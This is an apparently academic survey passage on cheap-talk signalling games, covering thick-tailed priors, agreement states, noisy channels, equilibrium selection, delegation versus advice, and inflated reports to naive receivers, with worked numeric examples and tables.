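The theorems of Kazıklı and colleagues, even those that do not assume log-concavity, require the mean excess to stay below a fixed number far out in the tail. The probability of extreme states must therefore fall at least exponentially fast, which rules out Pareto tails. Their limit on the number of intervals under an upward bias also depends on this requirement, because if the mean excess keeps growing, the distance between an action and the bottom of its interval has no fixed upper bound.

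Ambrus and Zhao find that under a fat-tailed prior the number of intervals always has an upper bound, and that the receiver's expected payoff falls without limit as the tail gets heavier, however small the bias. In *Publications & Working Papers*, Zhao lists the study as a working paper and concludes that cheap talk may be less useful in a world with more extreme events.

The result about payoffs is easy to see when there are finitely many intervals. At least one of them must be unbounded, and under a Pareto prior the variance within it grows without limit as the exponent falls towards 2.

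The upper bound on the number of intervals cannot hold for every thick tail, as a direct calculation shows. Take a Pareto prior with exponent α on the half-line from 1 upwards, let the bias be downward, and place the highest boundary at T. The mean excess there is T/(α − 1), so the action below T must be

T(α − 2)/(α − 1) − 2|b|.

If α is above 2, this action rises without limit as T does. When T is large, the bias hardly matters and each lower boundary is close to a fixed fraction of T. A large enough T therefore puts any given number of boundaries above the lowest state. As T rises, each time a new boundary crosses the lowest state, there is an equilibrium with one more interval than before. Every finite number of intervals is therefore possible, as under a log-concave prior, though there may be several equilibria with the same number.

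If α is 2 or less, the required action is negative for every T. All states are at least 1, so no interval of them can have a negative average. Babbling is therefore the only equilibrium with finitely many intervals, if the receiver still answers each message with the conditional mean. For a downward bias, a Pareto tail limits the number of finite intervals only when it is thick enough to make the variance infinite, which is also when the mean excess grows at least as fast as the threshold.

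The same construction works on the whole line if both tails are of the Pareto type with exponents above 2. It starts from the end opposite to the bias, and every finite number of intervals is again possible for any bias. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of financial returns, meets this condition because its tails have an exponent of 3.

For thick-tailed priors, the published theorems do not establish how many equilibria exist for each number of intervals, or whether more intervals always reduce the loss. The proofs for log-concave priors rely on the mean excess never increasing as the threshold rises, but under a Pareto prior it always increases.

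## Infinitely many intervals on a bounded state space

A partition can have infinitely many intervals even when the state space is bounded. Crawford and Sobel's limit on the number of intervals depends on a minimum gap between actions, which exists only if the two players' ideal actions differ by at least some fixed positive amount in every state. If the ideal actions coincide in one state, called an agreement state, the bias is close to zero in nearby states, and actions there can be arbitrarily close together. Noise in the channel between the players can have the same effect, even if their ideal actions never coincide.

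### An adviser who exaggerates in proportion

Suppose an investor's best position in an asset, x, measured in millions of dollars, is equally likely to be anything from $1 million short to $1 million long, so x is uniform on [−1, 1]. Her adviser earns more from larger positions and always wants one an eighth larger than is best for her. Her ideal is x and his is 9x/8, so his bias is x/8, which is upward when she should buy, downward when she should sell short, and zero when she should do neither.

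Under a uniform prior the investor responds to each interval with its midpoint. If t is a boundary, s the next boundary below it and u the next one above, her two responses are (s + t)/2 and (t + u)/2. Type t is indifferent between them if

9t/8 = (s + 2t + u)/4, which simplifies to s + u = 5t/2.

Boundaries that double at each step satisfy this, because t/2 + 2t = 5t/2. So the boundaries ±1, ±1/2, ±1/4, ±1/8 and so on form an equilibrium with infinitely many intervals on each side of zero. At the boundary 1/2, for example, the investor's responses are 0.375 and 0.75. The ideal action for an adviser who has seen 1/2 is 0.5625, halfway between them. Type 0 is alone in his interval and gets his ideal action, 0.

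The two actions on either side of a boundary t are 3|t|/4 apart, so the gap shrinks to zero as the boundaries approach zero. Away from zero, the usual limit on the number of intervals still applies. For example, only three intervals lie between 1/8 and 1. The adviser cannot reveal the exact state over any range of states.

An interval of width w has probability w/2 and variance w²/12, so it adds w³/24 to the investor's loss. There are two intervals of each width, and the total is

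(1/12)(1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + …) = 1/84, or about 0.012.

Under babbling the loss is 1/3. The advice removes 96% of the investor's uncertainty, but little of that reduction comes from having infinitely many intervals. The two outermost intervals account for seven-eighths of the remaining loss, and dividing the states near zero into ever smaller intervals barely reduces it.

### When the bias points the other way

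Now suppose the adviser is timid and his ideal position is 7x/8, an eighth smaller than is best. The players still agree at zero, and the bias is as large as before in every state. But the indifference condition becomes s + u = 3t/2, and an equilibrium can have at most five intervals, with inner boundaries at ±4/11 and ±10/11.

Under the first adviser, intervals widen with distance from zero, so very narrow ones can fit near zero. Under the timid adviser, intervals widen towards zero, so they cannot accumulate there. They cannot accumulate anywhere else either, because the bias is not close to zero anywhere else. An infinite partition therefore requires both an agreement state and a bias that points away from it.

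The following losses come from solving the two indifference conditions.

| Intervals | Investor's loss, adviser wants 9x/8 | Investor's loss, adviser wants 7x/8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 6 | 0.014 | no such equilibrium |
| Infinitely many | 0.012 | no such equilibrium |

With the timid adviser, adding a fifth interval makes both players worse off. The two outer intervals are then only 1/11 wide, which leaves a very wide one in the middle. Crawford and Sobel's condition (M) would rule this out, but it fails here despite the uniform prior, because raising the first boundary lowers the fifth.

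### Outward and inward bias in general

Gordon, restating results from an earlier paper, *On infinite cheap talk equilibria* (2010), classifies biases by comparing the sender's and receiver's ideal actions at the two ends of the state space. The bias is outward if the sender's ideal is no higher than the receiver's in the lowest state and no lower in the highest. It is inward if the sender's ideal is higher than the receiver's in the lowest state and lower in the highest. Since both ideals change continuously with the state, they coincide in at least one state under either kind of bias.

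Under an outward bias, an equilibrium exists for every finite number of intervals. In one round of the adjustment process from the half-line, the receiver responds to a partition and the sender then redraws the boundaries. Because the bias is outward, the lowest type always prefers the lowest action on offer and the highest type prefers the highest, so every message is still used. Each round therefore maps a partition with N intervals to a partition with N intervals. This map is continuous, so some partition maps to itself, and that partition is an equilibrium.

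For an inward bias, the theorem leaves open whether there is a largest number of intervals or every finite number occurs. Labels such as "inward" describe the bias only at the ends of the range, and the players' ideal actions may cross several times in between.

Gordon also asks which equilibria would survive small mistakes if the players kept adjusting to each other in this way. If an inward bias limits the number of intervals, at least one equilibrium with either the largest number or one fewer survives, apart from borderline cases. In games symmetric about the middle state, the surviving equilibrium always has one fewer. The timid adviser's game is symmetric, so the equilibrium with four intervals survives and the one with five does not. If the boundaries of the five intervals all start slightly too far to the right, each round of adjustment pushes them about 3% further from their equilibrium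 positions. Eventually the adviser stops using the top message, and four intervals remain.

No finite equilibrium passes this test under an outward bias. In the 9x/8 example, type 1 prefers an action of 1.125, which is more than the investor ever chooses. If only the very highest types sent a new message, the investor would respond with an action just below 1, and slightly lower types would start to send it too.

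### Managers and households

A bias that grows with the state can arise when the receiver has to balance the sender's needs against another goal. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, study a company with two divisions. Each manager knows the conditions in his own division, and headquarters makes one decision for each division. Headquarters wants each decision to suit local conditions, but also wants the two decisions to be close to each other. A manager who cares more about his own division than about the other wants less of this compromise, so he overstates how far his conditions are from the average. Only a manager whose conditions are exactly average has no reason to exaggerate.

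Let λ be the weight a manager puts on his own division's profit, with 1 − λ on the other's, and let δ be the importance of coordination relative to local fit. A manager who has seen x would like headquarters to believe (1 + β)x, where

β = (2λ − 1)δ/(λ + δ).

If coordination matters as much as local fit (δ = 1) and the manager gives his own division a weight of 0.6, then β = 1/8, as in the 9x/8 example. In Crawford and Sobel's uniform game, each interval is 4b wider than the one before. Here, the two intervals that meet at a boundary t differ in width by 4βt.

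Alonso and colleagues prove that the equilibrium with infinitely many intervals gives the company a higher expected profit than any other. The share of the prior variance that remains after a manager's report is β/(3 + 4β), which is 1/28 when β = 1/8. This formula is easier to work with than the one for a constant bias because it has no integer term for the number of intervals. As β grows, the share rises towards 1/4, the share that remains when the manager reveals only whether x is positive or negative.

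If the managers instead make their own decisions and report to each other, the same weights give β ≈ 0.26 and leave about 6% of the variance. The difference between the two arrangements narrows as coordination becomes more important. Headquarters then responds less to each report, which encourages managers to exaggerate, while managers who must coordinate with each other have more reason to report accurately. Leaving decisions with the managers can therefore be better even when coordination matters a lot.

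*Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (Munif, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same structure in electricity supply. Households report how urgently they need power, and an operator decides how much each one gets. The operator's marginal cost rises with total load, so its ideal allocation rises less steeply with a household's need than the household's ideal does. The two ideals are equal at one level of need. Above that level, the household wants more than the operator would give, and below it, the household wants less, so the bias points away from that level.

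If the operator sets a retail price that puts the crossing within the range of possible needs, the number of messages has no upper limit; otherwise it is finite. Munif and colleagues warn against judging communication by the number of messages, because the intervals may be very fine near the crossing and coarse elsewhere.

The number of intervals can have little effect on the loss, as the example of the 9x/8 adviser shows. If x is uniform on [0, 1], the crossing is at the bottom of the range and an equilibrium with infinitely many intervals exists, with a loss of 0.0119. If x is uniform on [0.1, 1], the crossing is just outside the range and at most four intervals fit, but the loss with four is only 0.0128.

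### Noise in the channel

In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) obtain infinitely many intervals without any agreement state. They keep the uniform prior on [0, 1] and the constant upward bias b but add noise to the messages, which are numbers between 0 and 1. With probability ε, the receiver gets a number drawn at random from that range instead of the sender's message, and she cannot tell that this has happened.

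The minimum gap depends on the lower of two neighbouring actions being no higher than the boundary t between them. With noise this can fail, because the message may be an error that carries no information about x. If the receiver puts the probability of an error at η, her action is (1 − η) times the average state in the interval, plus η times the prior mean of 1/2. For low states this raises her action, possibly above t.

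Suppose that η = 2b. If the receiver learned from a message that the state was x unless there had been an error, she would choose (1 − 2b)x + b. The sender's ideal action is x + b, which is higher by 2bx. His bias relative to her choice is therefore proportional to the state and vanishes at x = 0, so the noise in effect creates an agreement state at the bottom of the range.

With b = 1/18 and no noise, an equilibrium has at most three intervals. If one message in sixteen is replaced by a random number, there is an equilibrium with infinitely many, with boundaries at 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and so on. In the top interval the sender sends the number 1. In the next he sends a random number between 1/2 and 1, in the one below that a random number between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on. An error almost never produces exactly 1, so the receiver trusts that message fully and chooses 0.767. After a number between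 1/2 and 1, the probability of an error is 1/9, and she chooses 0.411. Type 8/15 would like 0.589, which is halfway between these two actions.

In general, Blume and colleagues construct an equilibrium of this kind whenever

ε ≥ 2b/(1 + √(2b))².

For the adviser who wants $50,000 too much on projects of up to $1 million, an error rate of about 5.8% is enough. If the error rate is above 2b, or 10% in his case, there are equilibria in which every type below some threshold sends his own message and gets his ideal action. But not every type can do so, whether or not the state space is bounded. The receiver never learns for certain which type sent one of these messages, because it could be an error.

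### How noise can improve advice

Noise is not useful because of the infinite partitions. With b = 1/18, the receiver's loss is 0.0190 in the equilibrium with infinitely many intervals. Without noise, at most three intervals fit, but the loss is only 0.0175, so the extra intervals do not make up for the lost messages.

A small amount of noise can still help both players, through equilibria with finitely many intervals. Blume and colleagues recount a 1991 example by Roger Myerson, in which the sender would reveal nothing over a reliable channel but has a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two states. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver cannot tell whether it got lost or was never sent. This uncertainty changes her response enough that the sender is willing to use the pigeon honestly.

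They find a similar effect when b = 0.1. Without noise, at most two intervals fit, with a boundary at 0.30, and the receiver's loss is 0.0308. With one error in 126 messages, there is an equilibrium with boundaries at 0.04 and 0.32. The upper two intervals use one message each and the lowest uses all the rest, so almost every error looks like a message from the lowest interval. The receiver answers those messages with 0.10, above the interval's midpoint of 0.02. Type 0.04 wants 0.14, which is halfway between 0.10 and the next action, 0.18, so he is indifferent between them. Without errors, he would find the lowest action much too low and switch to the next message.

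If messages never went wrong but the sender still used these three intervals, the loss would be 0.0280. The errors themselves raise it to 0.0285, and the receiver's inability to recognise them raises it to 0.0300. This final loss is still below the loss without noise. It also equals b(1 − b)/3, which Goltsman and coauthors had shown is the lowest loss any impartial mediator can achieve at bias b.

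A small enough amount of noise allows a better equilibrium for almost every bias below 1/2. The exceptions are 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and the other values of the form 1/(2N²), at which the best equilibrium without noise already does as well as any mediator could. For biases from 1/4 up to 1/2, where a reliable channel allows only babbling, any amount of noise allows some communication that benefits both players.

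### Three ways to get infinitely many intervals

An unbounded state space, like agreement states and noise, allows infinitely many intervals. A recent application is *Truth and Deception* (2026), where signals range over the whole real line. When lying itself carries no penalty, its model has exactly one equilibrium with each finite number of intervals.

| Cause | What allows more intervals | Where the intervals continue |
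|---|---|---|
| Agreement state, with the bias pointing away from it | The bias, and with it the gap between actions, shrinks to zero | Ever closer to the agreement state |
| Noise, with a constant upward bias | Possible errors pull low actions up towards the sender's ideal | Ever closer to the lowest state in the halving example |
| Unbounded states, with a constant bias and a log-concave prior | Actions stay at least 2\|b\| apart but never run out of room | Without end, in the direction opposite to the bias |

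Putting a floor and a ceiling on the states makes the number of intervals finite only in the third case.

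## Choosing among equilibria, and what the advice is worth

A game that allows infinitely many intervals also has equilibria with every finite number of intervals, so the value of the advice depends on which equilibrium the players reach. On a bounded state space with a log-concave prior, several quite different arguments lead to the equilibrium with the most intervals. If the number of intervals has no maximum, no such equilibrium exists, and some of these arguments fail.

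### What both players prefer in advance

In every equilibrium, the sender's expected loss equals the receiver's plus b², so before the sender sees x, they rank the equilibria the same way. Under a log-concave prior, both prefer equilibria with more intervals.

Kazıklı and colleagues give an example in which the prior is not log-concave and a third interval does harm. The state is 0 with probability 0.8, and 2, 4, 6 or 8 with probability 0.05 each. The bias is −0.9. In one equilibrium, states 0 and 2 share a message and states 4, 6 and 8 share another. The receiver answers with 0.12 or 6, and her loss is 0.59. In another equilibrium, states 0, 2 and 4 share a message while 6 and 8 have one each, and her loss is 0.90. The difference comes mainly from type 4, who wants 3.1. In the first equilibrium 6 is slightly closer to that than 0.12 is. In the second, the lowest action is 0.33, so he prefers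 it to 6. The receiver's error in state 4 then rises from 2 to 3.67, which costs her more than she gains by telling 6 from 8. (Full revelation, with five intervals and no loss, is also an equilibrium here, because the states are more than 1.8 apart. The equilibrium with the most intervals is still the best one, but the losses do not fall steadily on the way to it.)

When the prior is log-concave and the number of intervals has a maximum, the equilibrium with the most intervals is best for both players. When there is no maximum, every finite equilibrium is worse than the one with one more interval. Under the exponential prior with mean 1 and b = −0.1, the investor's loss is 0.117 with five intervals and 0.096 with infinitely many. Each interval added after the fifth removes slightly more than half of the remaining difference. Kazıklı and colleagues prove that the infinite equilibrium is better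 than all the finite ones, so this game has a best equilibrium. They do not prove this for other priors.

The choice between babbling and a few intervals matters far more than the choice between two large numbers of intervals. With eight intervals, the investor in this example loses only about 0.002 more than with infinitely many.

An agreement made in advance may not last once the sender knows x. Chen and colleagues do not find the shared ranking a compelling reason to expect the best equilibrium, because different types of sender want different equilibria. If the prior mean is μ, type μ − b gets his ideal action when the players babble. In the exponential example, this is the adviser who has seen 1.1. He wants an investment of 1.0 and gets it under babbling, but he gets 0.453 in the equilibrium with infinitely many intervals. The objection applies equally to bounded and unbounded states,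 and it motivates arguments that start from the sender's choice after he has seen x.

### Statements the receiver should believe

In other signalling games, economists often rule out equilibria by restricting what the receiver may believe after a message that the sender never sends in equilibrium. This does not work for cheap talk, because every equilibrium has a version in which the sender uses all the available messages and the receiver takes the same actions.

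In 1993 Joseph Farrell proposed a different test. It assumes that the sender always has some unused message, and that the receiver believes a new statement about x if the types it describes, and only those types, would gain from her believing it. An equilibrium fails the test if such a statement exists. Chen and colleagues report that when the uniform game has more than one equilibrium, all of them fail. In the three-interval equilibrium of the investment example, an adviser who has seen a value above 0.756 could say so. The investor would then put in 0.878 instead of 0.733, which would benefit every type above 0.756 and no type below it.

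Removing the upper bound on the state does not make Farrell's test useful for choosing among equilibria. With the exponential prior and b = 0.1, the investor's highest action is 3.02, and all types above 3.82 would gain from announcing that they are above that point, which would raise her investment to 4.82. On the whole line, if the prior is log-concave and the bias is upward, every equilibrium has a highest interval, and the types in its upper part can always set themselves apart in this way, so every equilibrium fails the test there too.

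### A type that nobody wants to imitate

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, which they call "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium satisfies it if the lowest type does at least as well as he would if the receiver knew his type. They single out the lowest type because an upward-biased sender wants the receiver to overestimate x, and would rather reveal his true type than be mistaken for the lowest one.

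In Crawford and Sobel's model, every equilibrium with the maximum number of intervals satisfies the requirement, because another interval would fit if type 0 preferred to reveal himself. Under condition (M), no other equilibrium satisfies it. With quadratic losses, the requirement holds if the lowest equilibrium action is at most 2b. Suppose it holds in an equilibrium with N intervals, and add another interval at 0, at first with zero width. Type 0 is then indifferent only if the next action is 2b. The interval with that average extends at least as far as the lowest interval of the original equilibrium, and by condition (M) every later boundary is also at least as high as the corresponding original one. Giving the first interval positive width pushes the boundaries further. The N + 1 intervals would therefore extend past the top of the range, so no equilibrium with N + 1 intervals exists.

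The argument requires a lowest state but not a highest one, as an exponential prior on the half-line shows. With mean 1 and b = 0.1, the lowest action is 1 under babbling, 0.52 with two intervals, 0.26 with three and 0.06 with four. Type 0 accepts a lowest action of at most 2b = 0.2, so only the equilibrium with four intervals passes. Four is also the maximum, because in the recursion for the widths another interval fits at the bottom exactly when the lowest action is above 2b.

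If the bias is downward, the type that nobody wants to imitate is the highest one, and this half-line has no highest type. Applying the requirement to type 0 instead would rule out every equilibrium, because he wants −0.1 and would rather reveal himself than accept any positive action. The whole line has neither a lowest nor a highest type. For a log-concave prior and a constant bias, the type the requirement refers to exists exactly when the number of intervals has a maximum. Chen and colleagues leave games without a clear lowest type to future research.

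We can supply the missing highest type by adding a ceiling and then raising it. If we cut off the exponential prior at 10 and keep b = −0.1, the requirement selects the equilibrium with 11 intervals. The lowest intervals are almost exactly 1.107 wide, which is the width of every interval in the infinite equilibrium without a ceiling. Raising the ceiling adds intervals at the top and barely changes those at the bottom, so the selected equilibria approach the infinite one. But under a uniform prior, the equilibria with the most intervals do not converge as the ceiling rises.

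A second way uses evidence. Chen and colleagues defend their requirement by supposing that a sender with an upward bias can prove that x is no higher than some figure. This seems harmless, because his temptation is to exaggerate. But type 0 can then prove who he is, and he does so in any equilibrium that violates the requirement. (Proof that x is no lower than some figure would change the game completely. The highest type would use it, then the next highest, and so on until every type had revealed himself.)

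For a downward bias, the harmless kind of evidence is proof that x is at least some figure. In the five-interval equilibrium under the exponential prior with b = −0.1, the highest investment is 6.65. If the adviser can prove that x is at least 7, an investor who sees the proof must invest some amount a of at least 7, whatever else she believes. An adviser for whom x equals a can offer the same proof and get a, which is 0.1 from his ideal. Without the proof, the closest he can get is 6.65, which is at least 0.25 from his ideal. He therefore deviates, and the equilibrium breaks down.

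The same reasoning eliminates every equilibrium with a highest action, and therefore every finite one. The infinite equilibrium survives because, whatever minimum the adviser proves, the investor can respond with an equilibrium action above it, which the adviser could have obtained without the proof. The result is the same on the whole line when the evidence points against the bias. So a test that selects the equilibrium with the most intervals on a bounded space selects one with infinitely many on an unbounded space, once the test no longer refers to a lowest type.

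Chen and colleagues also show that their requirement holds in the limit of two slightly altered games. In one, there is a small chance that the sender is always honest or the receiver always credulous. In the other, lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff. Both results assume states and messages between 0 and 1, and strategies in which higher types send higher messages.

### Dominated strategies and learning

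*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) reaches the equilibrium with the most intervals by assuming more about language. It keeps Crawford and Sobel's bounded states and an upward bias. The players share a finite list of messages in an agreed order, with at least N* messages, where N* is the maximum number of intervals. Higher types never send lower messages, and the receiver never answers a higher message with a lower action. If almost nobody sends a certain message, the receiver attributes it to the type on the boundary between those who send lower messages and those who send higher ones.

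The agreed order removes equilibria that differ only in which word means what. Without it, a strategy that uses "small" for large projects would be a good reply to an investor who understood it that way, and one could not rule it out as inferior. With it, and under condition (M), repeatedly deleting strategies that are never better and sometimes worse than another leaves only the outcome with N* intervals. (The exact notion of "worse" also compares the receiver's answers to messages that have probability zero.)

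In the investment example with three messages, the top message comes from an interval that ends at 1. The average state in that interval is at least 0.5, so the investor has no reason to answer with less. For the same reason, she never answers the bottom message with more than 0.5. An adviser who has seen less than 0.20 therefore never sends the top message, and one who has seen more than 0.70 never sends the bottom one. This narrows the investor's reasonable answers, which further narrows the adviser's choices, and the limits converge to the boundaries 0.133 and 0.467. If there are more than three messages, the adviser uses only the highest three, because the investor would answer the others with 0, which is too low even for an adviser who has seen 0.

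The same limits apply to learning. Gordon and colleagues show that if each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the other's previous strategy, play converges to the equilibrium with N* intervals from any starting point. They follow one sequence that starts from the lowest possible strategies and another that starts from the highest. Both converge to this equilibrium, and every other sequence stays between them, so it converges there too.

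Two parts of this argument fail on the whole real line. The investor's answer to the top message has no upper limit, so there is no highest strategy to start from. The argument also needs at least as many messages as the maximum number of intervals, but there is no maximum, so no finite list is long enough.

On the whole real line, best responses instead behave as they do on a half-line with a downward bias. Kazıklı and colleagues prove that, under a strictly log-concave prior, repeated best responses starting from any N intervals converge to the equilibrium with N intervals. For example, suppose the prior is standard normal, b = 1, and the adviser first switches messages at 0. The next boundaries are −1, −1.62, −1.96 and −2.14, and they approach the equilibrium boundary of −2.31. No interval can disappear, because the adviser's new boundary is always a point on the line. The players therefore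 end with as many messages in use as they started with, and players who start by babbling continue to babble.

On a bounded space, intervals can disappear, as they can on a half-line with an upward bias. In the investment example, if the boundaries start at 0.01 and 0.02, the investor answers with 0.005, 0.015 and 0.51. Even an adviser who has seen x = 0 prefers 0.015 to 0.005, so nobody sends the bottom message. Kazıklı and colleagues then drop that message, and the process ends at the two-interval equilibrium with its boundary at 0.40. Gordon and colleagues keep the message, and the investor still takes it to mean that x is 0. Her next answers are 0, 0.106 and 0.606, so advisers who have seen less than 0.003 start to use the bottom message again, and the process leads to three intervals. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about whether an abandoned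 message keeps its meaning.

New messages can also appear on the whole line. Suppose the players are in the two-interval equilibrium for the normal prior, and a few advisers with extremely low x start to use a third message. There are now three intervals, so by the theorem of Kazıklı and colleagues, play moves to the three-interval equilibrium and does not return. Every finite equilibrium is stable against small shifts in its boundaries, but none is stable against an additional message. Finite equilibria have the same weakness under the outward biases that Gordon studied. Learning can thus add intervals indefinitely, although it may be extremely slow. When b = 1, x falls in the third interval so rarely that the players would almost never get a chance to learn what the third message means.

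### Handing over the decision

The investor can let the adviser decide instead of asking for advice. He then invests x + b, and she loses b² in every state. He loses nothing, so he always prefers this to giving advice. She prefers it if b² is less than her loss in the equilibrium she expects.

Under a uniform prior on [0, 1], delegation beats every informative equilibrium. Delegation gives the investor a loss of b², while her loss with N intervals includes the term b²(N² − 1)/3, which is at least b² when N is 2 or more. With b = 0.05, her loss is 0.0025 if she delegates and 0.0159 with the best advice. If the bias is 1/4 or more, she can learn nothing from the adviser, but delegating is still better than deciding alone until b² reaches the prior variance of 1/12, at a bias of about 0.289. Above that, she should decide alone. She therefore never has a reason to ask for advice if she can delegate.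 Raising the upper bound on x strengthens the case for delegation. When x is uniform between 0 and 100 and b is still 0.05, the best advice leaves a loss of 1.67, while the loss from delegation remains 0.0025.

Dessein (2002) first made this comparison in detail in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*. He finds that a principal prefers to delegate to a better-informed agent as long as their conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Keeping a veto over the agent's choice typically makes her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. Later authors often summarise the result more strongly, as a preference for delegation whenever informative communication is possible.

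The stronger version is true for the uniform prior but not for the normal, which allows some informative communication at any bias. If b is at least the standard deviation σ, the investor's expected loss from delegating is b², which is at least the prior variance. Babbling is then at least as good as delegation, and any informative equilibrium is better. When b = σ = 1, the expected loss is 1 with delegation and 0.926 with advice. Cutting off the normal prior at ten standard deviations on each side would hardly change these figures, so the stronger version can fail on a bounded space as well. Whether it fails depends on whether the prior makes extreme states possible but rare.

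The next table, calculated directly, gives the bias at which the investor should stop delegating if the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and she expects the equilibrium with the most intervals.

| Prior | Direction of bias | Stop delegating at a bias of | Can the adviser still tell her something? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Either | 1.00 | No |
| Exponential, no upper limit | Upward | 1.00 | No |
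| Normal | Either | 0.955 | Yes |
| Laplace | Either | 0.92 | Yes |
| Exponential, no upper limit | Downward | 0.74 | Yes |

For the exponential prior, whether the investor should delegate can depend on the direction of the adviser's bias. If he wants $800,000 too much, he can't credibly tell her anything. She would lose 1 by deciding alone and 0.64 by delegating, so she should let him decide. If he wants $800,000 too little, delegating still loses her 0.64, but his advice reduces her loss to 0.58, so she should ask for it and decide herself.

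A mediator can also change whether communication or delegation is better. Under the uniform prior on [0, 1], the best impartial mediator leaves a loss of b(1 − b)/3, which is less than delegation's loss of b² once b is above 1/4. At b = 0.27, the losses are 0.066 with mediation and 0.073 with delegation. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, the mediator has interests of his own. A minister hears a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias, who filters the junior's reports and so makes it easier for the junior to be honest. Communication can then be better than delegation, the reverse of Dessein's conclusion.

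### Experts who choose what to learn

So far the sender has known x from the start. In Deimen and Szalay's *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (2018), he chooses what to find out. The receiver's ideal action and the sender's are random variables, each with mean zero and variance σ², and their correlation ρ is between 0 and 1. The sender can study each as precisely as he likes, at no cost. The receiver sees how precisely he has studied each one but not what he has found. In the main model, the two ideal actions have a joint Laplace distribution, and each can take any real value.

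If the receiver delegates, the expert learns his own ideal action perfectly and takes it, and her loss is 2(1 − ρ)σ². If she keeps the decision, an expert who knew only his own ideal action would have a bias proportional to what he had found, so she would discount his reports. He can do just as well for himself by learning her ideal action perfectly and his own only roughly, in proportions that make his best guesses of the two actions equal. He then has no reason to distort his report, so she follows it, and her loss is (1 − ρ)σ², half her loss under delegation.

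With a correlation of 0.8 and a variance of 1, the receiver loses 0.40 by delegating and 0.20 by asking for advice. Advice is better here only because the expert can choose what he learns. If he knew only his own ideal action, whether advising or deciding, she would lose 0.47 by asking for advice, so she would delegate. With his information fixed in this way, advice is better than delegation only if the correlation is below 2/3.

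The Laplace prior is a borderline case in which the expert is indifferent between several choices of what to learn, and Deimen and Szalay assume he picks the one best for the receiver. Under priors with thicker tails he strictly prefers that choice, at least if the players use symmetric equilibria. Deimen and Szalay compare priors by how much information gets through when the expert can reveal only whether his finding is positive or negative. This message removes 75% of the variance under a uniform prior, 50% under a Laplace prior and 25% under one of their thicker-tailed examples. An expert with a strong bias can convey little more than that. He therefore loses little by being biased under a uniform prior and studies what interests him, but with thick tails he loses most of his influence, so he studies what interests the receiver.

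With a constant bias, thick tails can instead make delegation far better than communication. Under the Pareto prior with exponent 2.1 and a bias of 0.607, the receiver's loss is 0.37 if she delegates and 15.5 in the better of the two-interval equilibria. Her loss from delegation is small because the sender's choice is never more than 0.607 from her ideal, however extreme the state. In Deimen and Szalay's model, the disagreement grows with the size of the adjustment, so extreme states cause large losses under delegation too.

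Their result also requires the receiver to commit before the expert starts work. If she can wait until she sees what he has studied, she always delegates. When the correlation is below 2/3, he learns just enough about her ideal action to make her willing to let him decide. If he could hide what he had studied, he would have no reason to take her interests into account, and his advice would be poor.

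## Full revelation when exaggeration is costly

In pure cheap talk, a biased sender never reveals a continuum of states exactly, even if the state space is unbounded. Kartik and colleagues found that, when the bias is upward and the states have no upper limit, a fully revealing equilibrium exists if misreporting lowers the sender's payoff even slightly or if some receivers believe his words literally. The sender inflates every report, and a receiver who understands this subtracts the inflation and learns the exact state.

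In this section, messages affect the sender's payoff directly, so the game is no longer cheap talk. A message is a number m with the literal meaning "the state is m". That meaning can affect the payoff because a trusting investor or an auditor responds to it, or because the sender dislikes lying.

When a strategic receiver infers the exact state, a sender of type x has a reason to exaggerate, because his loss would fall at the rate of 2b per unit if she took him for a slightly higher type. Honesty is not an equilibrium, since the first small exaggeration would cost an honest sender almost nothing. But the marginal cost rises as the report becomes more inflated, until it equals the marginal gain.

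### Many receivers, some of them naive

Suppose the adviser publishes one recommendation to many investors and cares only about how much they invest on average. A fraction q of them are naive and invest whatever figure he names. The others are strategic, which means that they know his reporting rule and work back from m to the state. Call their inference x̂(m). The adviser's loss is then

[(1 − q)x̂(m) + qm − x − b]².

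Setting its derivative with respect to m to zero gives

[(1 − q)x̂(m) + qm − x − b] × [(1 − q)x̂′(m) + q] = 0.

In a fully revealing equilibrium x̂(m) = x. If higher types send higher reports, x̂′ is positive and so is the second bracket. The first bracket must therefore be zero, which requires q(m − x) = b, or

m = x + b/q.

With b = 0.05 and one naive investor in ten, the adviser inflates his report by 0.50. If he has seen 0.40, he reports 0.90. The naive investors put in 0.90 and the strategic ones 0.40, for an average of 0.45, which is his ideal. He gets his ideal average in every other state too, so he cannot gain by deviating.

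The second bracket could be zero instead. Higher types would then send lower reports, with the slope that keeps the average investment the same after every message. Kartik and colleagues exclude such decreasing rules as implausible.

The result also covers partly naive investors, who discount the report but by the wrong amount. It requires that a high enough report can push investors' estimates as high as the adviser likes. If investors never believed the state was above a certain level, the effect would be the same as capping the state.

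Strategic investors lose nothing in this equilibrium, while each naive investor loses (b/q)². The average loss across all investors is b²/q, which rises as q falls because each naive investor's loss grows faster than their number shrinks. Kartik and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for regulators to separate banks' research from their investment business. In Crawford and Sobel's game, a bank would want that separation itself, because its bias only makes its reports less informative. When some investors are naive, the bank can profit from its bias, and compulsory separation protects those investors without affecting the others.

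### One receiver who may be naive

Now suppose there is only one investor, who is naive with probability q. The adviser's expected loss is

(1 − q)(x̂(m) − x − b)² + q(m − x − b)².

Differentiating, and then putting x̂(m) = x, gives a condition on his reporting rule m(x):

(1 − q)b = q(m − x − b)m′(x).

The rule m = x + b/q also solves this. If he inflates by a further amount d, an investor puts in d more, whether strategic or naive. His expected loss then rises by d², so he has no reason to deviate in either direction.

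But he no longer gets what he wants. A strategic investor puts in b too little for his taste and a naive one puts in b/q − b too much. In the pool these errors cancelled out, whereas here he suffers one or the other. His expected loss is

(1 − q)b² + q(b/q − b)² = b²(1/q − 1).

The following losses are for b = 0.05.

| Chance or share of naive receivers | Inflation | Adviser's loss, many receivers | Adviser's loss, one receiver | Loss of a naive receiver |
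|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
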